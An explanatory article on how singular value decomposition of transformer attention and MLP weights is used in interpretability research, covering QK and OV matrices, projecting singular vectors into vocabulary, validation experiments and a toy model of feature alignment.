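# Singular value decomposition as a guide to important directions in transformer weights and activations

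## What is a singular value decomposition of an attention head?

Singular value decomposition (SVD) is a method from linear algebra for writing any matrix as a sum of simple matrices, ordered by size. Each term links one input direction to one output direction, and a non-negative number, the singular value, gives the strength of the link. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks compute their outputs, apply SVD to transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer stores what it has learned in large matrices of unlabeled numbers. SVD turns each matrix into a list of directions that researchers can compare with properties of the text, such as whether a word is a name or has occurred before.

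Much of this work concerns attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one word to another. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, cite several studies in which the features a head uses lie close to its singular vectors. They use "the singular vectors of a head" to mean the singular vectors of one matrix, the product of the head's query and key weights. How a transformer handles its input explains what this matrix is and why researchers decompose it rather than another.

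### Tokens, the residual stream and attention heads

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use as a standard test case, the vector has 768 numbers. Most later work adopts the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), in which each token has a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads that vector, computes something from it and adds the result back, so the residual stream at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added.

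The 768 coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. Leaving normalisation aside, one could rotate the whole space, and rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it in the same way, without changing the model's behaviour. Elhage and colleagues therefore describe the residual stream as having no "privileged basis". Finding the directions the model uses requires a method other than reading off coordinates, and SVD is one candidate.

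Each of the 12 layers of GPT-2 small contains 12 attention heads. A head has four weight matrices. The query, key and value matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V have 64 rows and 768 columns, so they shrink a token vector to 64 numbers. The output matrix W_O has 768 rows and 64 columns and maps 64 numbers back to the full size. Let x be the vector of the token that the head is updating (the destination token) and y the vector of a token that it may read from (a source token). The head computes a query W_Q x and a key W_K y and takes their dot product, the attention score:

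score(x, y) = (W_Q x) · (W_K y) = xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K y

The head computes a score for the destination token itself and every token before it, and divides each score by √64 = 8. Softmax then exponentiates each scaled score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive attention weights that add up to 1. The head uses these weights to average the vectors W_V y of the source tokens, and W_O maps the average into the residual stream of the destination token.

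The four matrices act only in pairs. The QK matrix W_Qᵀ W_K gives the scores, so it governs where a head attends. The OV matrix W_O W_V maps what the head reads from a source token to what it writes into the destination token. Both are 768 by 768. Elhage and colleagues point out that the two can be studied separately, because the head's output is a linear function of the source tokens when the attention weights are held fixed. The products are used only for analysis. Elhage and colleagues also note that a model that multiplied them out while running would be very inefficient. The QK matrix has 589,824 entries, while its two factors together have 98,304.

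### The decomposition

The SVD of a matrix W is the sum

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + sᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

The numbers s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ sᵣ > 0 are the singular values, and the vectors u₁, u₂, … and v₁, v₂, … are the singular vectors. Each singular vector has length 1 and is at right angles to the others in its set. Each term sₖuₖvₖᵀ is a component of W. It has rank one, so it responds to a single input direction, vₖ, and produces a single output direction, uₖ.

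The blog post *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* explains the decomposition by building it one direction at a time. The first direction, v₁, is the vector of length 1 that W stretches most. The stretching factor is s₁, and u₁ is the direction of the resulting vector. The next step finds the vector that W stretches most among those of length 1 at right angles to v₁, which gives v₂, s₂ and u₂ in the same way. This repeats, with each new v at right angles to all the earlier ones, until W sends every remaining vector to zero. The u vectors are also at right angles to each other, although the procedure doesn't require it. If u₁ and u₂ were not, tilting v₁ slightly towards or away from v₂ would give a longer result, so v₁ would not have been the most stretched direction.

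Every matrix has an SVD. Its singular values are unique, and its singular vectors are almost unique. Flipping the signs of uₖ and vₖ together leaves the matrix unchanged, so the sign of a singular direction is arbitrary. If two singular values are equal, rotating their left and right singular vectors together within the planes they span also leaves the matrix unchanged.

For an attention head of GPT-2 small, the sum has at most 64 terms, although the matrix has 768 rows and columns. This is because a key consists of only 64 numbers, and any information about the source token that the key does not contain cannot affect the score. The rank of a product cannot exceed the rank of either factor, and the number of non-zero singular values equals the rank. The head thus compares a 64-dimensional slice of the destination token with a 64-dimensional slice of the source token and ignores the other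 704 dimensions of each.

In the OV matrix, the head reads from the source token along the singular vector vₖ and writes to the destination token along uₖ. In the QK matrix, it reads along both, uₖ in the destination token and vₖ in the source token, and produces a single number.

Eigenvalues offer another summary of the same matrices. A matrix only scales its eigenvectors, by factors called eigenvalues, so eigenvalues can help detect heads that copy tokens. Elhage and colleagues extended the OV matrices of a one-layer model to map tokens to tokens, and judged from the positive eigenvalues that 10 of the 12 heads were copying. They also warned that eigenvectors need not be orthogonal, so a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still make some tokens less likely to recur. Each set of singular vectors is orthogonal, but singular values are never negative, so they do not show whether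 an OV component copies a direction or cancels it. That depends on whether uₖ and vₖ point the same way or opposite ways.

### The attention score as a sum over components

Putting the SVD of the QK matrix into the formula for the attention score gives

score(x, y) = Σₖ (x · uₖ) sₖ (vₖ · y), with k running from 1 to 64

Each component's contribution is the product of the singular value, how far the destination token extends along uₖ, and how far the source token extends along vₖ. The contribution is large and positive when both tokens extend far along their directions with the same sign, and negative when the signs differ. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) bases a method for tracing circuits on this formula. Because a token's vector x is a sum of the outputs of earlier parts of the model, the method can split each contribution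 further by the part it came from.

A toy head with two components and a residual stream of three dimensions shows the arithmetic. Let

s₁ = 5, u₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), v₁ = (0, 0, 1)

s₂ = 1, u₂ = (−0.8, 0.6, 0), v₂ = (1, 0, 0)

Adding the two components gives the QK matrix with rows (−0.8, 0, 3), (0.6, 0, 4) and (0, 0, 0). Take a destination token x = (2, 1, 3). Its extent along u₁ is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and along u₂ it is −1.6 + 0.6 = −1. The third coordinate of x doesn't affect either value, because the third coordinate of both u vectors is zero. Suppose the head can attend to two source tokens, A = (1, 4, 0.3) and B = (−4, 1, 0).

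| Source token | v₁ · y | v₂ · y | Component 1 | Component 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 1 | 2 × 5 × 0.3 = 3 | −1 × 1 × 1 = −1 | 2 |
| B | 0 | −4 | 2 × 5 × 0 = 0 | −1 × 1 × (−4) = 4 | 4 |

Multiplying out xᵀWy directly gives the same scores. The queries and keys have two dimensions, so the head divides the scores by √2, and softmax then gives attention weights of about 0.20 for A and 0.80 for B. Token B's whole score comes from the component with the smaller singular value, but B still receives most of the attention because its vector extends far along v₂. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a component that added 100 to both tokens' scores would not change the weights.

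### What the best low-rank approximation is best at

The main mathematical reason to focus on the first few components is the Eckart–Young theorem, published in 1936. According to the theorem, the sum of the first r components of a matrix's SVD approximates the matrix at least as closely as any other matrix of rank r does.

"Closer" refers to the size of the difference between the two matrices, and the theorem holds for two common measures of that size. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. With this measure, the squared error of the approximation equals the sum of the squares of the singular values left out. The spectral norm is the most that a matrix can stretch any vector of length 1, and with it the error equals the first singular value left out, sᵣ₊₁. To prove that no other matrix of rank r has a smaller spectral error, we use the fact that v₁, …, vᵣ₊₁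 are r + 1 perpendicular vectors, so any matrix of rank r sends some combination of them with length 1 to zero. The original matrix W stretches that same vector to a length of at least sᵣ₊₁, so the two matrices differ by at least sᵣ₊₁ in the spectral norm.

The decomposition does not take into account how the model uses the matrix. In the toy head, the squared singular values are 25 and 1, so dropping the second component keeps 25/26, or 96 per cent, of the squared size of the matrix, the most any rank-one approximation can keep. But it changes the scores from 2 and 4 to 3 and 0, and the attention weights from 0.20 and 0.80 to about 0.89 and 0.11, so the head attends mostly to the first token instead of the second.

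The discrepancy arises because the Frobenius norm does not account for the distribution of real token vectors, the softmax, or what later layers do with the head's output. The squared Frobenius error is the average squared error on input vectors spread evenly in all directions, and real token vectors are not spread evenly. Researchers therefore have to test by experiment whether large singular values mark the important directions in trained models.

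Principal component analysis (PCA) applies the same decomposition to recorded activations instead of weights. It takes the SVD of a matrix whose rows are the activation vectors of many tokens, with their mean subtracted. The right singular vectors, called principal components, are the directions along which the activations vary most, and the squared singular values, divided by the number of rows, are the variances along them.

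### Why researchers decompose the product

The SVD of W_Q or W_K alone is largely arbitrary, because many different pairs of matrices produce the same attention scores. For any invertible 64 × 64 matrix M, replacing W_Q by M W_Q and W_K by (M⁻¹)ᵀ W_K leaves the product W_Qᵀ W_K unchanged, so all scores and attention weights stay the same. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves this in a short lemma. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes the same freedom on the output side, where W_V can be multiplied by an invertible matrix and W_O by its inverse.

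The simplest choice of M doubles every query weight and halves every key weight. The singular values of W_Q double, those of W_K halve, and the head behaves as before. As long as W_Q has full rank, another choice of M makes all 64 singular values of the new query matrix equal to 1. This removes the ordering of directions in W_Q, yet the model still produces the same text. Every choice of M preserves the 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream that W_Q reads from, so W_Q alone is enough to identify that subspace but not to rank the directions within it. The product of the query and key matrices does give a ranking, because its singular values and vectors do not depend on M. For this reason, *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) treats the QK and OV matrices as the canonical representation of a head.

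Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of key and value weights to save memory. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that the shared key weights can still be rescaled without changing the QK matrices, but only if every query head in the group is rescaled by the same compensating factor. Each query head still has its own QK matrix, but the source-side singular vectors of all heads in a group lie in the same subspace because they come from the same key weights.

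### Normalisation, biases and rotary position encoding

The formula xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K y describes an idealised head. Real models differ from it in up to three ways, and each affects which matrix the researcher decomposes.

Before a layer reads the residual stream, GPT-2 applies layer normalisation, which subtracts from each token vector the mean of its entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. Elhage and colleagues show that every step except the division is fixed, so one can absorb it into the neighbouring weights and biases. Doing so changes the QK matrix and therefore its singular vectors. The division remains, and its divisor differs from token to token. For a single pair of tokens, and biases aside, it multiplies all 64 contributions by the same factor, so their proportions don't change. The factor varies between source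 tokens, so a comparison of their scores has to include it.

Many models, GPT-2 among them, also add learned constants to the queries and keys, the biases b_Q and b_K. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, put these constants into the matrix. They attach an extra coordinate with the constant value 1 to every token vector and enlarge the QK matrix by a row and a column that hold the effects of the biases, which in GPT-2 small makes it 769 by 769. Multiplied out, the score then has four terms:

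- the destination token with the source token, as before
- the destination token with the key bias
- the query bias with the source token
- the query bias with the key bias

The second and fourth terms do not involve the source token, so they add the same amount to every source token's score, and softmax cancels them. The enlarged matrix still has a column for them, which affects its singular values and vectors.

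Franco, Rohr and colleagues leave the matrix alone and change the token vectors. Their tool is the pseudo-inverse W⁺, the matrix that comes nearest to undoing W. If W_Q has full rank, then W_Q W_Q⁺ is the identity, and so

W_Q x + b_Q = W_Q (x + W_Q⁺ b_Q)

Adding the fixed vector W_Q⁺ b_Q to the destination token and W_K⁺ b_K to the source token therefore has the same effect as the biases, so the plain QK matrix then gives the correct scores. Both treatments are exact, but they decompose different matrices, so the first component in one study may not correspond to the first component in the other.

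Rotary position encoding causes more trouble because it gives a head a different QK matrix for every distance between two tokens. GPT-2 adds position information to the token vectors at the start, so the QK matrix acts on it as it does on any other information in them. Models such as Pythia and Gemma 2 instead rotate each query and key by an amount that depends on the token's position. The rotation turns pairs of numbers, each pair at its own speed, so a query of 64 numbers has 32 pairs if the rotation covers all of it. The score then depends on the distance between the two tokens, and the QK matrix for that distance is W_Qᵀ R W_K, where R is the corresponding rotation.

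*A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) separates the query-key product under rotary encoding into a static part, W_Qᵀ W_K, and a remainder that changes with the distance between tokens. Any invertible M still leaves the static part unchanged, but to leave the matrices for all distances unchanged, M may only rotate and rescale each rotary pair of dimensions separately. In a head with 32 pairs, M then has 64 adjustable numbers instead of 4,096. Two heads can therefore have the same static QK matrix and still attend differently to distant tokens, so the static product does not completely describe a head that uses rotary encoding.

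How much the static part leaves out varies from head to head. Bento measured the ratio of the remainder's squared Frobenius norm to that of the static part, averaged over distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, in four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters. The ratio was lowest in induction heads, which continue a repeated passage by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it. Its rank correlation with a score for induction behaviour lay between −0.55 and −0.74. The ratio measures how strongly position could affect a head, so a head with a high ratio may still ignore position on a given text.

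Franco, Rohr and colleagues again modify the token vectors so that each head needs only one matrix. They replace the destination vector x with W_Q⁺ R W_Q x, where R is now the rotation for that token's own position, and treat the source vector the same way with W_K. The static QK matrix then gives the exact score. If the model also has biases, as Pythia does, they add the bias vectors before rotating. This method needs a single SVD per head, whereas an earlier version needed a separate matrix for each distance between tokens. The derivation requires that W_Q and W_K have full rank and that no direction in them is so weak that inverting it magnifies rounding errors. They checked this with the condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, which was below 1,000 for every head they examined in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B.

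The repair makes the singular vectors of a rotary model harder to interpret. Component k measures the rotated token along uₖ, which is the same as measuring the original token along a direction that changes with its position. If both tokens move ten places later in the text and their vectors stay the same, the total score doesn't change, but each component's share of it generally does.

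## What do a head's top singular vectors mean when translated into words?

A singular vector of a head in GPT-2 small is an unlabelled list of 768 numbers. Researchers often label it by treating it as the model's final output and checking which words it makes most likely.

### Reading a direction through the unembedding

After its last layer, a language model multiplies each token's residual stream by the unembedding matrix. This matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 in GPT-2, and the product is one score per token, the logit. A higher logit makes a token more likely to come next. The vocabulary projection method applies the same multiplication to a singular vector:

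1. Compute a head's OV matrix and its SVD.
2. Take uₖ, the direction along which component k writes to the residual stream.
3. Multiply uₖ by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token.
4. Sort the tokens by score and read the top ten or twenty.

Suppose a toy model has three dimensions and four tokens, with the unembedding rows "fire" = (1, 2, 0), "flame" = (2, 1, 1), "the" = (0, 0, 3) and "ice" = (−1, −2, 1). For u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the scores are 2.2, 2, 0 and −2.2, so the list begins with "fire" and "flame". Because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, each component also has a list for −u, which here begins with "ice". Both lists matter because the head writes along −u whenever the source token's vector has a negative dot product with v.

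Researchers can project the read direction vₖ in the same way. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so the list for vₖ contains the tokens whose embeddings extend furthest along vₖ.

A word list covers only part of a component's effect. Let a be the attention weight that the head gives to a source token y, and let w be the unembedding row of some output token. Leaving aside normalisation and later layers, component k adds this amount to the output token's logit:

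a × sₖ × (vₖ · y) × (uₖ · w)

The list ranks tokens by the last factor and leaves out the attention weight and vₖ · y, which depend on the text. If vₖ · y is zero for every token the head attends to, the component writes nothing, however clear its word list is.

### From neurons to singular vectors

The projection is older than its use with SVD. In 2020 a blogger writing as nostalgebraist applied the unembedding to the residual stream at every layer, a technique known as the logit lens. Geva and colleagues later applied it to the weights of MLP layers, which follow the attention heads in each layer of a transformer. An MLP layer multiplies a token's vector by a matrix W_in, applies a simple non-linear function to each number in the result, and multiplies the output by a second matrix, W_out. The numbers that W_out multiplies are the neurons. Each column of W_out is the vector that one neuron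 adds to the residual stream, so projecting that column gives a word list for the neuron.

*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended the projection to all of a transformer's weight matrices. Multiplying a QK matrix by the embedding matrix on both sides gives a table in which each entry estimates how strongly one token attends to another. The same operation on an OV matrix estimates which tokens the head promotes after reading a given token. The derivation calls for an inverse of the embedding matrix, but Dar and colleagues used the transpose because people read only the top of a list of 50,000 tokens, and the top tokens represented the vector poorly when they used the pseudo-inverse.

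They also split each head into rank-one pieces by pairing each query dimension with the matching key dimension, and each value dimension with the matching output dimension. Unlike the singular vectors of the product, these pieces can change when the head's weight matrices change but their product stays the same.

Later in 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black of Conjecture, an AI safety company, applied the projection to singular vectors in a post on the Alignment Forum. They had tried the earlier code on neurons and found that most word lists mixed unrelated topics, so they thought the published examples made the method look better than it was. They took the SVD of OV matrices and of the MLP matrices W_in and W_out. Each component of an MLP matrix has one singular vector in the residual stream and one in the space of neurons, and the projection gives a word list only for the first.

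Most of the examples come from GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers with 16 heads each. In head 10 of layer 22, the second singular vector translated into words about writing, the third and fourth into words about recordings, the fifth and sixth into words about journals and newspapers, and the seventh into words about social media. The vectors of head 3 in the same layer shared no common theme, but many had a clear theme individually, such as frost, rain, the undead or dogs. Opposite ends of a direction sometimes had opposite meanings, such as fire and ice.

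The vector with the largest singular value was usually an exception. Its two lists mostly held the most and least frequent tokens in the vocabulary, so the strongest component in these heads was often the least informative. The method also worked much less well on QK matrices. Millidge and Black suggested that these matrices deal with syntax more than topics. An induction head, for example, matches repeated tokens regardless of their meaning.

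### Who judged the word lists?

Millidge and Black estimated that 70–80 per cent of the top 50 singular vectors in the later layers were highly interpretable. In the first of two counts, both on MLP matrices, they labelled 960 vectors by hand, 40 from the W_in matrix of each layer of GPT-2 medium, at about three a minute. They accepted a vector if roughly 70–80 per cent of its top tokens shared a theme. The accepted share was higher in later layers. Within a layer, it was low for the first vector, highest for the middle ones and lower again for the last.

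The other count used GPT-3 to name the theme of each list. A second prompt checked the name, and a vector counted as interpretable if both steps agreed. This count covered the first 30 vectors of every MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, medium and large. The interpretable share often rose from 40–50 per cent in early layers to 80–90 per cent in late ones. But when compared by singular-vector rank, it stayed at about 70–80 per cent across all 30 ranks, without the rise and fall in the hand count. Millidge and Black called this difference a major inconsistency. They had no correct labels to check against, and they warned that GPT-3 tended to find themes where there were none. Neither count covered 50 vectors in any one matrix, so the estimate for the top 50 is an extrapolation.

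Random matrices, projected as a baseline, showed no themes. Chance therefore does not explain the clusters, but the comparison does not show whether SVD picks better directions than another way of decomposing the same matrix. If everything a head writes concerns places, a random mixture of its 64 write directions will probably favour place names too. A more informative baseline would draw random directions from the space that the head writes to. Singular vectors may do little better than this baseline where their singular values are nearly equal, because they are then close to arbitrary mixtures themselves.

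Automatic scores need their own baseline. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) examined sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large set. The autoencoders' quality scores were broadly similar for trained transformers and for transformers with random weights. A high automatic score is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the thing described.

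The case against neurons has also weakened since 2022. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. Some neurons may be useful for tracing a computation even if their word lists are confusing.

### Why early layers read badly

*Traveling Words* (2023) separately tested OV matrices by projecting both the read and write directions of each component. It found no interpretable pattern in the heads of layer 0 and only one interpretable head in layer 5, whose words came from politics and chemistry. Millidge and Black saw the same decline in interpretability towards the start of the model, where they more often found directions for parts of speech, numbers, punctuation and fragments of words.

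The unembedding matrix is trained to read the residual stream after the last layer. If a head in layer 2 writes a direction, later heads and MLP layers can read it, cancel it or transform it before it reaches the unembedding. So even if a direction from an early layer translates into an unreadable list of words, later layers may still use it consistently.

In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) measured this effect in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 layers. They cut each layer's W_out and attention output matrix into blocks of columns and took the SVD of each block. They added a write direction to the residual stream while the model read short texts, and recorded the change in the next-token logits. The table gives the rank correlation between these changes and the scores from the unembedding. A value of 1 would mean that the scores put all tokens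 in the same order as the measured changes.

| Layers | MLP output | Attention output |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.53 |
| 9–12 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.53 to 0.55 |
| 18–24 | 0.35 to 0.69 | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| 25 | 0.91 | 0.75 |

In the first six layers, an MLP direction's word list predicts almost nothing about its effect. Between those layers and the last, the list predicts part of the effect. The high value in the last layer is almost guaranteed, because only the final normalisation and the unembedding follow the last MLP. Manvi and Tajreen report that every matrix they tested passed their checks, but they required a correlation of only 0.05, or a similarly small overlap between the top 20 tokens, and waived this check for the first six layers.

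*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) replaces the whole model with a linear system that reproduces its output for one input sequence. Golden decoded the singular vectors of these systems into tokens for Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models. This avoids the problem of depth, because each system already includes the later layers and the unembedding therefore suits its output directions. The result holds only for that input sequence.

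### Does the model use the direction?

Millidge and Black tested some directions by subtracting sₖuₖvₖᵀ from an OV matrix, which removes one component and leaves the others unchanged. They removed the "fire" component from head 3 of layer 22 and gave the model a prompt where the expected next word was "fire". The log-probability of "fire" fell much more than when they removed other components of the head. Removing the "ice" component raised the log-probability of "fire".

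This is better evidence than a word list, because deleting the direction could matter only if the head was writing along it on that prompt. But layer 22 is the second to last, where the unembedding acts fairly directly on what the head writes, so the experiment does not support interpretations of directions in earlier layers. Deleting one component also rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, which Millidge and Black attributed to processing being spread over many parts of the network.

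*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (Xue and Andrzejak, 2026), an ICML spotlight paper, treats the singular components of MLP matrices as basic units, called detector-effector units. In each unit, one singular vector detects a pattern in the input, and the strength of the match determines how much the matrix writes along the other. For W_out, the input pattern is a combination of active neurons, so the detector can't be translated directly into words. The paper also introduces Subspace Contribution Analysis, which estimates how much each unit contributes directly to a prediction. This helps because a direction can be readable without the model using it. In experiments on the GPT-2 family, the method found the dominant pathways with orders of magnitude less computation than methods that train a second network. It saves computation by using the weights directly, which doesn't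 establish whether each unit corresponds to one concept.

Manvi and Tajreen measured how much of a layer's output lies along its singular vectors. On 16,384 tokens of Wikipedia text, they computed the share of the output's squared length along each direction and subtracted the share along a random direction. For W_out in layer 6, the average was 0.016 for singular vectors of the whole matrix and 0.001 for the output vectors of single neurons. In layer 12 the neurons' average was slightly higher, at 0.018 against 0.015, so a singular vector of an MLP matrix is not always a more active direction than a neuron.

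Singular vectors of the column blocks scored far higher, at 0.107 and 0.122, so Manvi and Tajreen recommend using blocks, but their comparison is biased towards them. The shares along n perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so their average cannot exceed 1/n. Vectors from different blocks need not be perpendicular, so the same output can be counted several times along near-copies of one direction. With the default settings, the attention output matrix yields eight directions, so the average for perpendicular vectors cannot exceed 0.125. In layer 18, the whole-matrix vectors averaged 0.102, close to that limit, while the block vectors averaged 0.383.

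A more demanding test is whether a direction's label predicts when the model uses it. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, ran such a test on directions found without SVD. They split each neuron's weight vector into directions for which a few tokens score far above all the others. Their search therefore selects for readable word lists, whereas SVD doesn't use the vocabulary.

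Avrahamy and colleagues checked the labels by having a language model write 40 texts that fitted a direction's description and 40 that did not. A direction passed if the neuron responded significantly more strongly to the fitting texts. In two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, 46–71 per cent of directions passed, compared with 33–49 per cent for features from sparse autoencoders and 17–25 per cent for a random baseline. They chose layers that align well with the vocabulary, and the method's advantage over chance was largest in middle and late layers. The same test would suit a head's singular vectors, because a label taken from the list for vₖ should predict which texts make the component write.

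### Vision models

Vision transformers use image patches as tokens, so they have no vocabulary to project onto. *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (2023) projects weights onto the vectors of image classes instead. In *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues used CLIP, a model that maps images and captions into a shared space. They took the SVD of the OV matrices in the last four layers of its image encoder, mapped each write direction into the shared space and compared it with the vectors of phrases from ConceptNet, a large database of everyday concepts. One head's first vector matched "pink red" and "scarlet reds", and another's matched phrases about winter.

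These first vectors are more specific than GPT-2's, which translate into lists of frequent words. Davis Brown found a pattern closer to GPT-2's in convolutional networks, an older type of vision model. The top singular direction was less interpretable than the others, and in one network it often responded to fur or hair, a texture common to many image classes.

Gentile and colleagues also tested how much of a vector its nearest phrases capture. When they rebuilt each vector from these phrases, the result stayed far from the original even with 50 phrases, although a language model rated the lists as highly coherent. The lists look clear because the nearest phrases tend to repeat one part of the meaning, but they leave out the rest. For example, a direction for a red apple might match only "apple" or only "red". Millidge and Black found a similar loss in GPT-2 when they embedded a singular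 vector's top tokens again, since the cosine similarity with the original was only about 0.5. Instead of taking the nearest phrases, Gentile and colleagues choose each new phrase to capture what the earlier ones missed, with a bonus for related meaning. This gave closer reconstructions while keeping the lists coherent.

Gentile and colleagues then used the labels to choose which components to delete from CLIP. They tested the model on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, where it originally classified 73.5 per cent of the pictures correctly. Deleting the components with labels about backgrounds raised accuracy to 82.7 per cent overall, and from 47.9 to 70.6 per cent in the worst-performing group. Deleting the same number of random components lowered overall accuracy to 72.0 per cent and worst-group accuracy to 45.1 per cent. The labels could therefore be used to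 predict which deletions would help, which can't be shown just by checking that the labels look plausible. A stricter control would also match the singular values of the deleted components.

Research on the QK matrices of vision transformers relies less on translating singular vectors into words. Pan and colleagues (2024) studied how image patches interact by treating the two singular vectors of each component as a pair of features. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) separates a patch's content from its position and measures how much each component contributes to interactions between the two. In a model trained on labelled images, a few of the top components accounted for most of this interaction.

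## Why would singular vectors match the features a head uses?

A match between singular vectors and features needs an explanation because the singular vectors on each side of a QK matrix are orthogonal, whereas features can point in any direction. A model that stores more features than it has dimensions cannot keep them all orthogonal. If a head responds to two features of the destination token that are 60 degrees apart, at most one of them can coincide with a left singular vector.

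According to Franco and colleagues, a single match requires something to make one of the head's components point along a feature, and several matches in one head also require the features to be nearly orthogonal. No one has a list of a language model's true features, so Franco and colleagues trained a small artificial model where they could see both the features and the singular vectors.

### A model with known features

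The artificial model joins an attention head to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Elhage and colleagues used this autoencoder in 2022 to study superposition. It gives each of N features a direction w₁, …, w_N, usually in a space with fewer than N dimensions. Each feature occurs in a token with a fixed probability, at a random strength aᵢ between 0 and 1, and the token's vector is the sum

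x = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a_N w_N

The autoencoder estimates each strength from this vector as max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ), where bᵢ is a learned constant. If w₁ and w₂ overlap, w₁ · x is non-zero even for a token that contains only feature 2. This interference causes errors, although the cut-off at zero removes the negative part.

The head scores pairs of tokens with a QK matrix, as in a transformer. Franco and colleagues define the head's task with a table T. The entry in row i and column j is how much the target score increases when feature i is at full strength in the destination token and feature j is at full strength in the source token. Softmax turns the target scores into target attention weights. Training adjusts the features and the head's matrices together to reduce both the reconstruction error and the mismatch between the head's attention weights and the target weights.

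The first experiments used 20 features in 10 dimensions. Without the head, the features settled into ten pairs of opposite directions, one pair per dimension. Franco and colleagues then added a head that should attend when feature 1 occurs in the destination token and feature 2 in the source token, with every other entry of T set to zero. After training, the QK matrix W had a single large singular value. Its left singular vector pointed along feature 1 and its right singular vector along feature 2.

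The product w₁ᵀWw₂ has to be large while wᵢᵀWw₂ has to be small for every other feature i, so Ww₂ points roughly along w₁. By the same argument, Wᵀw₁ points roughly along w₂. Applying W and then Wᵀ to w₂ therefore gives WᵀWw₂ ≈ c w₂ for some number c, which means w₂ is approximately a right singular vector of W.

Training also made the two features the head uses orthogonal to the other 18, which shared the remaining eight dimensions.

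A larger run had 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 feature pairs, with target scores from 26 down to 7 in steps of 1. All 40 features of interest aligned with singular vectors, and the singular values reflected the target scores. These features also became orthogonal to the other 60. If they are also orthogonal to each other, they take up 40 dimensions, and the other 60 features share the remaining 10.

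In a run with four pairs, Franco and colleagues found that the pair with the highest target score aligned first. Its destination feature hardly moved, while the first left singular vector turned towards it and reached its final position at about step 1,500 of 10,000. The second left singular vector kept moving until about step 4,000, after which the second feature abruptly turned towards a position orthogonal to the first. The remaining pairs followed the same pattern. Franco and colleagues suggest that the attention task turns singular vectors towards features, while the reconstruction task makes the features orthogonal. The singular vectors can follow the features as they move, so the features can become orthogonal without making attention worse.

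The alignment persisted across different random seeds, attention-task weights spanning two orders of magnitude, 10 to 30 features, and head dimensions from 4 to 10. In the default setting, each feature was present in 52 per cent of tokens, so an average token contained about ten features. The alignment also persisted when this frequency was lowered to 3.8 per cent, but not below that, because the relevant pairs occurred too rarely for the model to learn them.

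They also trained a version with rotary position encoding. The target scores of three feature pairs did not depend on the distance between the two tokens, while the score of a fourth pair oscillated with distance, with a period of about 16 tokens. All four pairs aligned with singular vectors of the static QK matrix, which is the QK matrix at distance zero. The head read the three distance-independent pairs mostly through its slowly rotating dimensions, and the fourth through the two dimensions that rotate with the same period as its target score. This is a favourable case, because the target used one of the frequencies built into the head and the context was only 16 tokens long.

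### The theorem and its conditions

Franco and colleagues back up the single-pair result with a theorem, in which the features are fixed and only the head learns. Let f₁, …, f_N be the features that can occur in the destination token and g₁, …, g_N those that can occur in source tokens, all of length 1. Define the matrix

C_f = f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ + … + f_N f_Nᵀ

and define C_g from the source features in the same way. C_f describes how the features are spread over the space, and it plays the part of a covariance matrix. According to the theorem, the trained QK matrix has rank one, and its singular vectors are proportional to

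C_f⁻¹ f₁ on the left and C_g⁻¹ g₁ on the right

This holds under four conditions:

- each feature occurs independently with the same probability, which is neither 0 nor 1
- the head chooses between at least two source tokens
- C_f and C_g are invertible, so the features cover every dimension
- the target scores come from the matrix α(C_f⁻¹f₁)(C_g⁻¹g₁)ᵀ for some positive number α

The mismatch in attention is smallest only when the head's weights equal the target weights for every input. With equal weights, the head's scores and the target scores can differ only by a constant, which softmax ignores. Subtracting the score of the first source token from the score of each other source token removes it and leaves

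xᵀ(W − W_target)(yⱼ − y₁) = 0

for all token vectors x and yⱼ that can occur. Under the first three conditions, x and the differences yⱼ − y₁ vary in every direction of the space, so W must equal W_target.

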